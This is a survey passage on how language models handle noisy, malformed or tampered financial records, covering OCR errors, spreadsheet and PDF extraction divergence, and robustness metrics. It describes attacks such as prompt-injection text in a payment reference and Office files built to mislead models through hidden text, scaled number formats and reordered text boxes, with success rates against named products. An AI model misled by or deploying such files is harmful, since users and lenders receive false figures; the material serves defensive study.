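# Robustness of language models to noisy, malformed or manipulated financial records

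## Financial records as input to a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read bank statements, transaction lists, invoices and company accounts. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when such a record has been damaged, rearranged or tampered with. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly, as steady performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts. Robustness is easier to define precisely for financial records, because most questions about them have one right answer, usually a number.

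A bank statement covers one account over a fixed period, often a month. The top of the statement gives the bank's name, the account holder, the account number, an address and the statement date. A table below has one row per transaction, with the date, a short description, the amount and the running balance, which is the previous balance plus the new amount. Some banks print the amount as a single signed number, while others use a debit column for money out and a credit column for money in. A transaction log stores the same rows in machine-readable form, often without a balance column.

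Here is an invented statement, small enough to check by hand.

| Date | Description | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Opening balance | | 1,200.00 |
| 02/03 | Salary | +2,450.00 | 3,650.00 |
| 03/03 | Rent | -1,100.00 | 2,550.00 |
| 05/03 | SQ *GREENLEAF 0417 | -18.50 | 2,531.50 |
| 07/03 | Transfer in | +0.02 | 2,531.52 |
| 09/03 | Energy | -94.60 | 2,436.92 |

The dates put the day first, so 02/03 is 2 March. Each balance follows from the one above it (2,531.52 minus 94.60 is 2,436.92), so a reader can recalculate a missing amount from the balances on either side. The descriptions cannot be reconstructed this way, and "SQ *GREENLEAF 0417" alone does not show whether the account holder bought vegetables or garden tools. The transfer of 0.02 came from outside, so the sender may also have written its reference text, as many payment systems allow.

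### Who has models read these records

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service, launched in May, that links to accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, sorts transactions into categories and answers questions about them. Anthropic followed in November with a feature in Claude that covers up to two years of transactions, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT on its own benchmark, and the default model scored 79 out of 100. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for incomplete or garbled account data.

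Lenders also use the same rows to judge borrowers by the money moving through their accounts. This practice, called cash-flow lending, helps small firms with little or no credit history. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for small businesses in Malaysia. Software first reads the account details and transaction table from each PDF statement. A fraud check looks for signs of editing, such as mismatched fonts, and sends suspect files to a bank officer. Other modules trace money moving in circles between related accounts, sort transactions by purpose and compute figures such as the average and lowest balance. A statistical model then estimates the probability of default.

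The scoring test used six months of transactions from each of 611 loan applicants, 93 of whom had defaulted. It measured AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter; guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression (a standard statistical method) reached 0.647 with application-form details alone, 0.763 with statement data alone, and 0.806 with both. The validation set held only 37 defaulters, so another sample could shift these figures a good deal, though the three inputs ranked in the same order in cross-validation on the training data.

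The scorer's most informative single feature was growth in the average balance, which errors in the balance column would corrupt. Ng and colleagues tested extraction and scoring separately, so it is unknown how far such errors would move a credit score. The scorer was not a language model, and the study considered language models only for reading the statements.

### From file to answer

A record starts as a file, which may be a PDF from the bank, a spreadsheet export or a photograph of a printed page. Even at this stage, a page may be missing, the photo may be blurred, or somebody may have edited the PDF.

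Next, an extractor pulls the text out of the file. For a scan or photograph, it uses OCR (optical character recognition), which turns an image of text into characters and may misread 94.60 as 84.60. A digital PDF already stores text, but the stored text leaves out words that appear only in images, and banks often put their name in a header image. Ng and colleagues tested extractors on about 110 statements from Malaysia's six largest banks. On the AmBank files, PyMuPDF, a library that reads the stored text, never recovered the bank's name, even when the language model GPT-4.1 interpreted its output. An OCR tool that worked from a picture of the page got the name every time.

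Tables were harder than headers. Descriptions that wrapped onto a second line, merged cells and inconsistent date formats all caused trouble. Ng and colleagues scored each cell by its similarity to the true text:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The score based on it was averaged once over only the rows that the system had roughly matched and once over all rows. With the small model GPT-4o-mini paired with one OCR tool, the balance column scored 96.8% on matched rows and 78.4% on all rows. With GPT-4.1 and the same tool, it scored 95.7% and 96.7%. The smaller model's errors therefore came mostly from losing or misaligning whole rows, since the digits were nearly right in the rows it matched.

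A small text error in a bank statement can greatly change an amount. If an extractor reads a closing balance of 2,436.92 as 7,436.92, seven of the eight characters still match, a similarity of 87.5%, but the balance is off by 5,000.

The best extractor in Ng and colleagues' comparison used hand-made templates of each bank's layout rather than a language model, and it found every transaction row in the test. They expect templates to do less well where layouts vary. The language models they compared date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

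After extraction, a program serializes the table, writing it out as a line of text so that a language model can read it. Suppose a bank statement has separate debit and credit columns, followed by a balance column. The debit cell in a salary row is empty, so a program that skips empty cells writes the date, "Salary", 2,450.00 and 3,650.00. Every character is correct, but the salary is now in the debit position and the balance is in the credit position.

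The model receives this text as tokens, short chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. An amount like 2,436.92 usually takes up several tokens, and a tiny edit can change where they begin and end. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making small edits to test questions, gives examples of correct answers becoming wrong after edits that a separate judge model had rated as preserving the meaning. It does not establish which surface property causes the errors. Damaged text also takes up more tokens. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) report in *Expect the Unexpected* that simulated OCR errors raised the token count of company annual reports by a factor of about 1.3. A long log may then exceed the model's input limit, and if the software cuts it to fit, some months of records are lost.

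A language model can pick the wrong row or add incorrectly even when the record is clean. If a figure is missing, the model may supply a plausible one. The correct response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the record lacks the information needed.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the action that follows. ChatGPT and Claude launched their account links without the power to move money, so an error does harm by misleading the user. OpenAI has said it wants to move "from answers to action", for instance from recommending a credit card to submitting the application. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, already lets them ask to connect a customer's bank account during a conversation, and PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) uses loan refinancing as its example. A direct link avoids OCR errors because it doesn't rely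 on scans or PDFs, but the records still contain cryptic descriptions and any text that a stranger wrote into a payment.

### Three kinds of damage

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, made to see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers commonly divide perturbations into natural ones, which nobody intends, and adversarial ones. Dividing the natural ones further is useful for financial records.

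Random noise changes single characters or cells without any pattern, as when OCR reads 94.60 as 84.60. A reader can catch this error in the example statement because the energy row no longer adds up. In a malformed record, the content is intact but the structure or notation is broken, and the same fault tends to affect every row. For example, if an export drops all the decimal points, rent becomes 110000 and the closing balance becomes 243692. The balances still add up because every figure is a hundred times larger.

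An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to an input to get a particular wrong output. A loan applicant might raise the salary on a PDF bank statement and adjust the later balances to match. A stranger might send a payment of 0.02 with a reference worded as a command to the model. The second example is an indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in data as if its user had given them.

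The literature uses the word "adversarial" loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, classify ordinary spelling mistakes in a prompt as a matter of adversarial robustness, although such mistakes are not intended to fool a model.

A model's average score over many random errors is a fair guide to how random errors will affect it. For a malformed record, the average is useful only alongside an estimate of how often that fault occurs in real files. It is nearly useless against an attacker, who can try many versions of a record and keep the one that works. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is a broad benchmark that scores models on their worst result across several versions of each question. It leaves out attacks because measuring them takes many queries, each adapted to the model's earlier replies, which was considered unfeasible at the benchmark's scale.

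### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly on clean records and 90% on damaged ones has lost 5 points. The robustness ratio divides accuracy on damaged records by accuracy on clean ones, here 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. It is useful for comparing a strong model with a weak one, because a 20-point drop leaves a model that started at 98% with about 80% of its original accuracy, but leaves one that started at 40% with only half.

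Both measures compare averages and ignore which questions went wrong. Worst-case accuracy, the measure in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, counts a question only if the model gets it right under every tested version of the input:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j} c(i,j)$$

Here n is the number of questions, and c(i,j) is 1 if the model answers question i correctly under version j and 0 otherwise. The minimum over j is 0 if the model answers question i incorrectly under at least one version.

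The table gives the number of correct answers from three invented models, each answering 20 questions about a clean record and four damaged versions of it.

| Model | Clean | Misread digits | Blank cells | No decimal points | Extra rows | Right under all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| C | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 15 |

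Models A and B both drop by 5 points and have the same ratio. Model A misses the same extra question under every kind of damage, so its worst-case accuracy is 18/20, or 90%. Model B misses a different extra question under each kind, so its worst-case accuracy is 75%. Model C's accuracy does not drop, which gives it a ratio of 1.0, but its worst-case accuracy is also 75%. Each kind of damage makes it miss a different question that it answered correctly on the clean record, and it happens to answer correctly the one it had missed.

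Real models behave like model C. In the tests of *perturber*, which did not use financial records, replacing words with easily confused ones barely changed any model's accuracy, yet changed about fifty of each model's answers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 399 general questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly and rewrote each in up to six ways. The model failed on 93 of them (23%) under at least one rewrite. Kamble and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 0.95 on questions about annual reports and at least 0.92 under any single perturbation, but 0.85 in the worst case.

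Adding versions of a record can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so a score from five versions is not comparable with a score from twenty. Random errors also lower it. If a model answered each question correctly 97% of the time and its failures were random, it would answer only about 86% of the questions (0.97⁵) correctly in all of five runs on the same clean record. Testers can separate this random variation from the effect of the damage only if they repeat the clean run.

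### Why testers keep the answer fixed

Most stress tests use answer-preserving perturbations, which are changes to the record that leave the correct answer the same. For example, a tester can blank out the energy amount and ask how much the account holder paid in rent. The answer is still 1,100.00, so the tester needs no new answer key, and any error is the model's failure. *V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on synthetic tables and company filings by damaging only cells outside the calculation.

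If the tester blanks out the rent amount instead, marking gets harder. A good model might recover the amount from the balances by subtracting 2,550.00 from 3,650.00, but it should abstain if the log has no balances. Someone has to decide in advance which response counts as correct for each record.

It is also easy to assume wrongly that a change preserves the answer. Deleting the 0.02 transfer doesn't affect a question about rent, but it changes the answer to one about the number of transactions. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* reports an AI-assisted audit of 600 pairs of original and rewritten questions, which accepted only 261 as surely the same task under a strict standard. Some of the apparent fragility in such tests may be due to questions that changed.

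A model can score well on answer-preserving tests and still fail when a scanner damages the figure it needs. These tests also don't check whether a model's answer changes when it should. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* distinguishes invariance, where the output should stay the same, from equivariance, where a change in the input should change the output. A program that answered 1,100.00 to every question about rent would pass any invariance test on the example statement, but it would fail if the rent were raised to 1,150.00 and the later balances lowered by 50.00 to match.

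## Reading scans and photographs

### Two routes from image to data

Software can extract data from a picture of a bank statement in two ways. In the older method, optical character recognition (OCR) software locates and recognizes the text in the image, and a language model then picks out the dates and amounts. In the newer method, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, extracts the fields directly from the picture. The OCR method produces an intermediate text that a person can compare with the page. The direct method does not, but the model can use the position of an amount on the page, which plain OCR text may lose.

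Comparisons between OCR pipelines and vision-language models depend heavily on which systems the testers choose. In *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, Vatsi and Jagadeesh (2026) tested both on 4,013 degraded images, which were general pictures rather than financial records. The best OCR pipeline answered 57.5% of questions exactly right, against 38.0% for a vision-language model. But they had fine-tuned that pipeline (trained it further on examples of the task), and fine-tuning raised scores by up to 29.5 points. That is more than the 19.5-point gap between the two systems, so the extra training may explain the result better than the type of system does.

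Either route can misread a digit. Suppose the salary in the example statement is read as 2,460.00 instead of 2,450.00. The line now has the date 02/03, the description "Salary", an amount of +2,460.00 and a balance of 3,650.00. Nothing on that line reveals the error, because the date is valid, the amount is correctly formatted and as plausible as the true one, and the balance can only be checked using the opening balance on the line above. Adding 2,460.00 to that opening balance of 1,200.00 gives 3,660.00 instead of 3,650.00. In a transaction log with no balance column, nothing would reveal the error.

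### Broken characters and plausible numbers

OCR software works mainly from the shapes of characters, so a faint page tends to produce visible errors, such as "2,4S0.00" for the salary, which a program that expects a number can reject at once. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) lists substituted characters, wrongly divided words and scrambled columns as the typical failures of two common OCR engines, Tesseract and EasyOCR.

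Many OCR errors are harder to spot. In *Benchmarking OCR Pipelines with Adaptive Enhancement for Multi-Domain Retail Bill Digitization* (2026), EasyOCR had a character error rate (the edit distance divided by the length of the true text) of 14.2% on shop bills, but junk characters made up only 1.7% of its output. Most of its errors therefore seem to have been missing characters or ordinary characters in the wrong place, which would include wrong digits.

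A vision-language model transcribes a page piece by piece, using both the image and what text usually comes next. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents, describes this as helpful on clean modern pages and harmful on badly degraded ones. For example, in *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". All four answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on each of three tries.

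Specialized OCR systems and weaker general models also make different kinds of errors on financial pages. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 systems transcribed 859 pages, mostly legal agreements and company filings, with no bank statements. Specialized OCR systems tended to repeat the same mistakes, such as "transfessor" for "transferor", which a simple replacement rule could fix. Weaker general models made more varied errors, and sometimes completed a sentence with text from an earlier one that began the same way.

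He and colleagues also checked whether transcription preserved 9,481 facts marked by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 98.6% of the numbers and GPT-5 only 66.8%, though omitted numbers counted as wrong, so GPT-5 didn't necessarily misread the rest. The OCR pipeline MinerU2.5 preserved 98.8% of the numbers but only 54.1% of the currency symbols and units. Ordinary text-similarity scores didn't reflect such differences. Qwen3.5 matched slightly more of the original words than Llama 4 Maverick (98.1% compared with 98.0%) but preserved fewer of the facts (89.7% compared with 96.9%).

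Plausible errors are especially troublesome when they are consistent with each other. A cheque gives its amount in figures and in words, and a bank treats a mismatch as a sign of fraud or a processing error. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) tested models on 124 public cheque images whose two amounts differed. Given the whole cheque, GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 9.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 4.0%. The researchers then blacked out the figures, left the words visible and asked for the amount in figures. The models should have abstained, but GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 71.0% of the cheques and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 52.4%.

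Matching amounts don't prove that a model copied one from the other, but the direction of the effect suggests it. Hiding the words instead of the figures left agreement at about 6% for both models on a larger set of 243 cheques, some of which had an amount missing from the answer key. Confidence scores were a poor safeguard. GPT-4.1's reported confidence was about 95 out of 100 when its two amounts matched on these cheques, compared with averages of 84 for figures and 75 for words over the whole set. A bank that sent only low-confidence or mismatched cheques to a person would miss many of these errors. Choi and colleagues did not test statements, but a model that adjusted a balance to fit a misread amount would weaken a running-balance check in the same way.

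### Four fields from a cheque

The most detailed comparison of systems also uses cheques. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, generated 3,748 synthetic cheque images from a table of known values. They used 2,998 for fine-tuning and kept 750 for testing, with different field values and backgrounds in the two sets. Each system had to return the payee, amount, date and bank, but could leave a field empty if it was unreadable.

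The images came in five grades of damage, from "Clean" (10% of them) to "Extreme" (15%). Patel and colleagues say that business scans combine perspective distortion, rotation and noise, but they did not focus on heavy rotation or strong scan noise. They also did not break the scores down by grade, so the study ranks systems on a mixture of clean and damaged images without measuring how much accuracy falls with damage.

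The field scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of returned values that are correct) with recall (the share of true values that the system finds). A perfect score is 1. The last column gives the share of cheques with all four fields right.

| System | Payee | Amount | Date | Bank | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.772 | 0.999 | 41.7% |
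| OCR, then GPT-4.1 | 0.874 | 0.994 | 0.769 | 1.000 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4.1 from the image | 0.856 | 0.963 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 45.4% |
| Azure Content Understanding | 0.780 | 0.960 | 0.795 | 0.988 | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.468 | 0.993 | 14.8% |
| OCR, then hand-written rules | 0.305 | 0.721 | 0.162 | 0.264 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 88.9% |
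| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 88.4% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, fine-tuned | 0.807 | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.995 | 46.7% |
| SmolVLM-500M, fine-tuned | 0.728 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.938 | 45.1% |
| SmolVLM2-256M, fine-tuned | 0.587 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.818 | 22.4% |

The two GPT-4.1 rows compare the routes with the language model held constant. With OCR, the model scored higher on amounts (0.994 against 0.963) and slightly lower on dates. Nearly every system did best on bank names, but the prompt named the only three banks, so a model had to choose from a list rather than transcribe a name. Four of the five commercial systems did worst on dates, while Azure Content Understanding did slightly worse on payees than on dates.

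Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on dates, with 304 correct values and 686 wrong ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{304}{304 + 686} \approx 0.31$$

Claude's recall was 0.99, but its precision was low. Patel and colleagues explain that Claude over-extracted, returning every string on the cheque that looked like a date, so it rarely missed the real date but added many false ones. GPT-4.1 did the same to a lesser degree, with a precision of about 0.65 from the image and a recall near 1.

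The published counts do not quite fit this explanation. Claude's 304 correct dates and recall of 0.99 imply that the 750 cheques had about 307 true dates in total, but GPT-4.1's figures for the same cheques imply more than 600. The scoring most likely counted a wrong date as a false value without also counting the true date as missed. The 0.99 would then mean only that Claude almost never left the field empty. If every cheque had one date, Claude found it on at most 304 of 750, or 41%. Over-extraction can't be the whole cause, because a list of every date on a cheque would include the right one.

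Patel and colleagues tested on GPT-4.1 whether better instructions would solve the date problem. They tried five changes: a higher image-detail setting, telling the model to act as a cheque parser, hints about orientation, an explicit month/day/year format, and worked examples of rotated or misread cheques. Date accuracy rose from about 79% to about 81%. The standard prompt already specified the date format, so repeating it could add little, but the small total gain suggests that wording was not the main problem.

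Fine-tuning did far more, bringing the two Qwen models to about 0.96 on dates. Some of that improvement was specific to the training cheques. On 400 Indian-style cheques from another source, the smaller Qwen model's overall F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. Its training cheques were all from 2024, and it gave the date of every new cheque as 06/05/2024, which would look ordinary to a lender who saw only one output.

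### Rotated receipts

Fewer tests compare clean and damaged versions of the same financial image. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) did this with 347 scanned receipts and similar documents from a public dataset. They left a quarter of them upright and turned the rest by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then measured the share of four fields that each system extracted correctly. In a third run, a small model first detected the angle and turned the image upright.

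| System | Upright | Rotated | Robustness ratio | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (OCR) | 49.1% | 24.1% | 0.49 | 49.0% |
| docTR (OCR) | 64.5% | 15.6% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6% | 68.2% | 0.94 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 29.1% | 0.81 | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 0.74 | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 0.99 | 70.1% |

The OCR engines lost the most accuracy when pages were rotated. docTR scored almost exactly what it would have if it had read the upright quarter of the pages as well as usual and failed on the rest, about 16%. The vision-language models lost less, but their losses varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 16 points, while the cheaper Flash version lost less than one. Good accuracy on upright pages is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on sideways ones.

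Correcting the angle brought every system in the table back to within about two points of its upright score. Rotation is unusually easy to repair because the image still contains all the information. Blur and glare can destroy digits, which can't then be recovered from the image alone. The receipt scores average four fields, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for totals than for names. Results could also differ for a photographed statement page, which is longer than a receipt and has dozens of amounts in narrow columns.

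### What the strongest models still misread

The models in the cheque and receipt tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks, but their mistakes are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several providers on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

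The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of question variants at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

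Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once, so these figures overstate how often a model errs on an ordinary easy question. Su and colleagues filtered their benchmark more strictly. They began with image questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra solved 53.9% of the remaining character-recognition questions and 45.3% of those on reading text content, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. These scores apply only to hard cases, but they show that a leading model can still fail three times in a row on text that a person reads easily.

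Consistency matters for statements because a single page contains many numbers. The example statement has 11 amounts and balances. He and colleagues measured 98.6% accuracy on numbers for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At that rate, a model would transcribe all 11 correctly about 86% of the time if its errors were independent. For a page of 40 transactions, each with an amount and a balance, the figure drops to about 32%. Real errors cluster on visually complex pages, so a model would transcribe more statements than that without a mistake, but the statements with mistakes would tend to have several.

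## Converting files into text

Many financial records reach a model without being photographed or scanned. A fund may send its accounts as an Excel workbook, and a bank may offer transactions as a spreadsheet or a digital PDF. Such files store exact characters, so OCR errors don't arise. But the model usually reads text produced by an extractor, which can differ from what a person sees when they open the file.

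OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* says that ChatGPT extracts the digital text from document files and discards any images, except for PDFs on its Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude also extracts only the text from documents other than PDFs, and it looks at the visual content of a PDF only up to 100 pages. One reason is cost, since Li (2026) estimates in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that using a vision-language model to read images of an Office document's pages costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting its text.

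Li uses the term "extraction divergence" for a difference between the extracted text and the normal on-screen view. An Excel, Word or PowerPoint file is a compressed bundle of smaller files that store text, formatting and layout separately. The programmer of an extractor must decide which parts to include, how to interpret stored values and in what order to write them out. Programmers have made these decisions differently from one another, and often differently from Microsoft in its own applications.

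### Which parts to include

Excel can hide a row without deleting it. Suppose an account holder keeps the example statement in a workbook and hides the rent row. The visible payments then total 113.10 (18.50 plus 94.60). An extractor that ignores the hidden setting still includes the rent in the text, so a model that adds correctly will answer 1,213.10. Both totals are correct for the rows they cover, but the model's total includes a row that the user can't see.

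Extractors can also make the opposite error and drop visible text. Several Word extractors skip footnotes, so a note that a company's accounts are unaudited would never reach the model.

Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors for both errors. Li first analyzed the source code to find where extraction libraries could read text, then placed unique marker strings in test documents and searched each extractor's output for them. In 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor's output differed from the on-screen view. At 19 of them it included text that a person can't see, and at the other 12 it left out text that a person can see. Presentations accounted for 10 of the 19, and Word documents for 8 of the 12. In spreadsheets, the unseen text that was extracted included hidden rows and sheets, while some extractors dropped sheet names and chart text.

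### How to interpret a value

Excel stores a number separately from the format that controls its appearance. A format can show 12,000 as 12 or 0.08 as 8%, or hide a value entirely, but Microsoft explains that Excel still calculates with the stored value. Formats that scale numbers down are a common way to present accounts in thousands.

In Li's main example, the total in a budget spreadsheet is stored as 1,000,000 but formatted to display as $1,000. Li gave a cell like this to the seven extractors that read spreadsheets. The table also shows how many kinds of location each extractor diverged in.

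| Extractor | Hidden text passed on | Visible text dropped | Output for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpyxl | 4 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| markitdown | 3 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| calamine | 3 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| pandas | 3 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Docling | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| unstructured | 3 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Apache Tika | 4 | 0 | $1,000 |

Six of the seven converters output the stored figure without applying its format. Apache Tika applied the format, but it also included as much hidden text as any of the others.

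The stored figure may be the right one. If the budget has the heading "in thousands of dollars", the total is a million dollars, and an accountant would want the model to use 1,000,000. But a model that applies the heading to the stored figure will report a billion. If the sheet has no such heading, a manager may approve what looks like $1,000 while the model reports $1,000,000. Li takes the on-screen view as the standard, which makes sense for a study of deception but is less clearly right for someone who needs the model to do arithmetic.

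### In what order to write

Converting a PDF into text turns a two-dimensional page into the single sequence that a model reads. PDF files place text by coordinates and may store it in a different order from the one on the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, give the example of six items in two columns. A person reads across the rows, from A to F, but an extractor that follows the stored order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. If a bank's software wrote the table in a PDF statement one column at a time, such an extractor would output all the dates, then all the descriptions, then all the amounts. Every character would be correct, but a model would have to count positions to match "Rent" to -1,100.00 in the example statement.

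Li found similar problems with slides. Given four text boxes in two rows, only one of five PowerPoint extractors extracted them in the order a person would read them. Spreadsheet cells are less prone to this problem because they have fixed rows and columns, but floating text boxes and charts can still be misplaced.

### Divergence by accident

Extracted text can differ from what appears on screen even when nobody has tampered with the file. In September 2008, Barclays was buying the US assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers and sent its lawyers a spreadsheet of nearly 1,000 rows with the contracts to include. Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* reports that the law firm had to reformat the file and convert it into a PDF for the bankruptcy court's website the same day. Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep* (2008) describes how a first-year lawyer, working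 late at night, didn't notice that 179 of the contracts were hidden. They became visible during the work and ended up on the list, and Barclays had to ask the court to exclude them. No language model was involved, but an extractor that ignores whether rows are hidden makes the same mistake every time.

Li searched 2,229 real files from a government document collection and national open-data portals to see how common such features are. Of the 917 spreadsheets, 68 (7%) had a number format that materially changed a displayed value, usually by scaling it. Hidden sheets appeared in 6% and hidden rows in 5%. These were public-sector files rather than bank exports, and workbooks from finance departments may use scaling formats more often.

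*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 synthetic private-equity workbooks, based on the layouts of eight real ones, after an ordinary conversion to text. The converter wrote raw values such as 1200000.0 where a workbook might show $1.2M, and it included hidden rows. It kept only the top-left value of a merged cell and lost all bold type, borders and colours. Bold type usually marks a subtotal or a section heading in these workbooks, so after conversion both looked like ordinary data.

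The best of ten model configurations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of the questions correctly. The three best averaged 93.6% on simple lookups but only 66.7% on counting questions, such as how many companies each fund owned. Counting requires the model to find where one fund ends and the next begins, which the formatting lost in conversion had helped to show. Ravnik and colleagues used only one conversion method, so their results don't separate its effect from ordinary reasoning errors. They also accepted numerical answers within 5% of the true value, which would allow an error of about 120 in the example statement's closing balance.

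### Five misleading files

An attacker can exploit the same differences. Li made Office documents for five scenarios, each of which looked ordinary on screen but had a different meaning after extraction:

- A report contained a hidden claim that the company held a security certificate.
- A manual gave a safety limit only in its footer.
- A spreadsheet total had a scaling number format.
- Text boxes in a contract clause, read in the wrong order, reversed who owed what to whom.
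- Hidden letters in an audit report turned "authorized" into "unauthorized".

None of these files gave the model any instructions, so a filter for indirect prompt injection would have nothing to find.

In October 2026, Li ran each scenario ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which write and run their own programs to inspect files. An attack counted as successful if the answer adopted the misleading reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The table shows the number of successes out of ten.

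| Product | Number format | Hidden claim | Altered word | Footer | Text order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 86% |
| Codex | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 82% |
| Claude | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
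| Antigravity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22% |
| All products | 88% | 65% | 61% | 58% | 50% | 64% |

The number format was the most effective, misleading seven of the eight products in at least nine of ten trials. It is also the scenario closest to everyday financial work. Li tested only a few documents per scenario and ran them repeatedly, so the 88% doesn't estimate how many such spreadsheets would mislead a product. The repeats mainly show how consistent each product is, and most chat assistants either failed all ten times or never failed. The results for chat assistants and coding agents also aren't strictly comparable, because Li asked the assistants only to summarize each file but gave the agents a request suited to the document. Li asked the agents for the total due on an invoice in the number-format scenario and for a summary, usually of a named topic, in the other four.

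To separate the models' effect from the extractor's, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the text that markitdown had extracted from four of the misleading files, leaving out the text-order scenario. All three models gave the misleading answer in all ten trials of every scenario, and they answered correctly every time when given the text of clean versions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the line items, but the line items had lost the same scaling, so the sum agreed. A running-balance check would miss the error for the same reason, as it does when an export drops every decimal point.

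A more capable model would not have done better, since the extracted text contained no sign of the number format. Products failed less often when they used more than that text. Google's Gemini assistant failed in every trial, while Antigravity, its coding agent, failed in 22%. Antigravity unpacked the files, and in the number-format scenario it reported that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Li saw the same pattern in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the underlying model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and failed in every trial. Grok-4.6, which also used a vision-language model to inspect the displayed document, never failed.

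PDFs gave similar results. Liu and Ming catalogued 25 ways in which the extracted text of a PDF can differ from its visible page, then tested seven commercial services on them in March 2026. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25. Three Claude models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15, which suggests that Anthropic's file processing mattered more than the model. In 1,260 control runs with the discrepancies removed, no service gave the misleading answer.

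The length of a PDF can also change how a service reads it. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 discrepancies in documents of up to 80 pages, probably because it worked from page images. At 120 pages, it was vulnerable to 21 of them, and Liu and Ming note that Gemini gave the user no sign of the change. A borrower who combines a year of business bank statements into one file could easily pass that length.

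### Prism

Li's proposed defence, Prism, rebuilds the on-screen view of an Office document before the text reaches the model. The file format's published specification fixes most of that view, including which rows are hidden and how each number format works, so Prism can usually calculate it without opening Excel or Word. For a file f, the calculation is:

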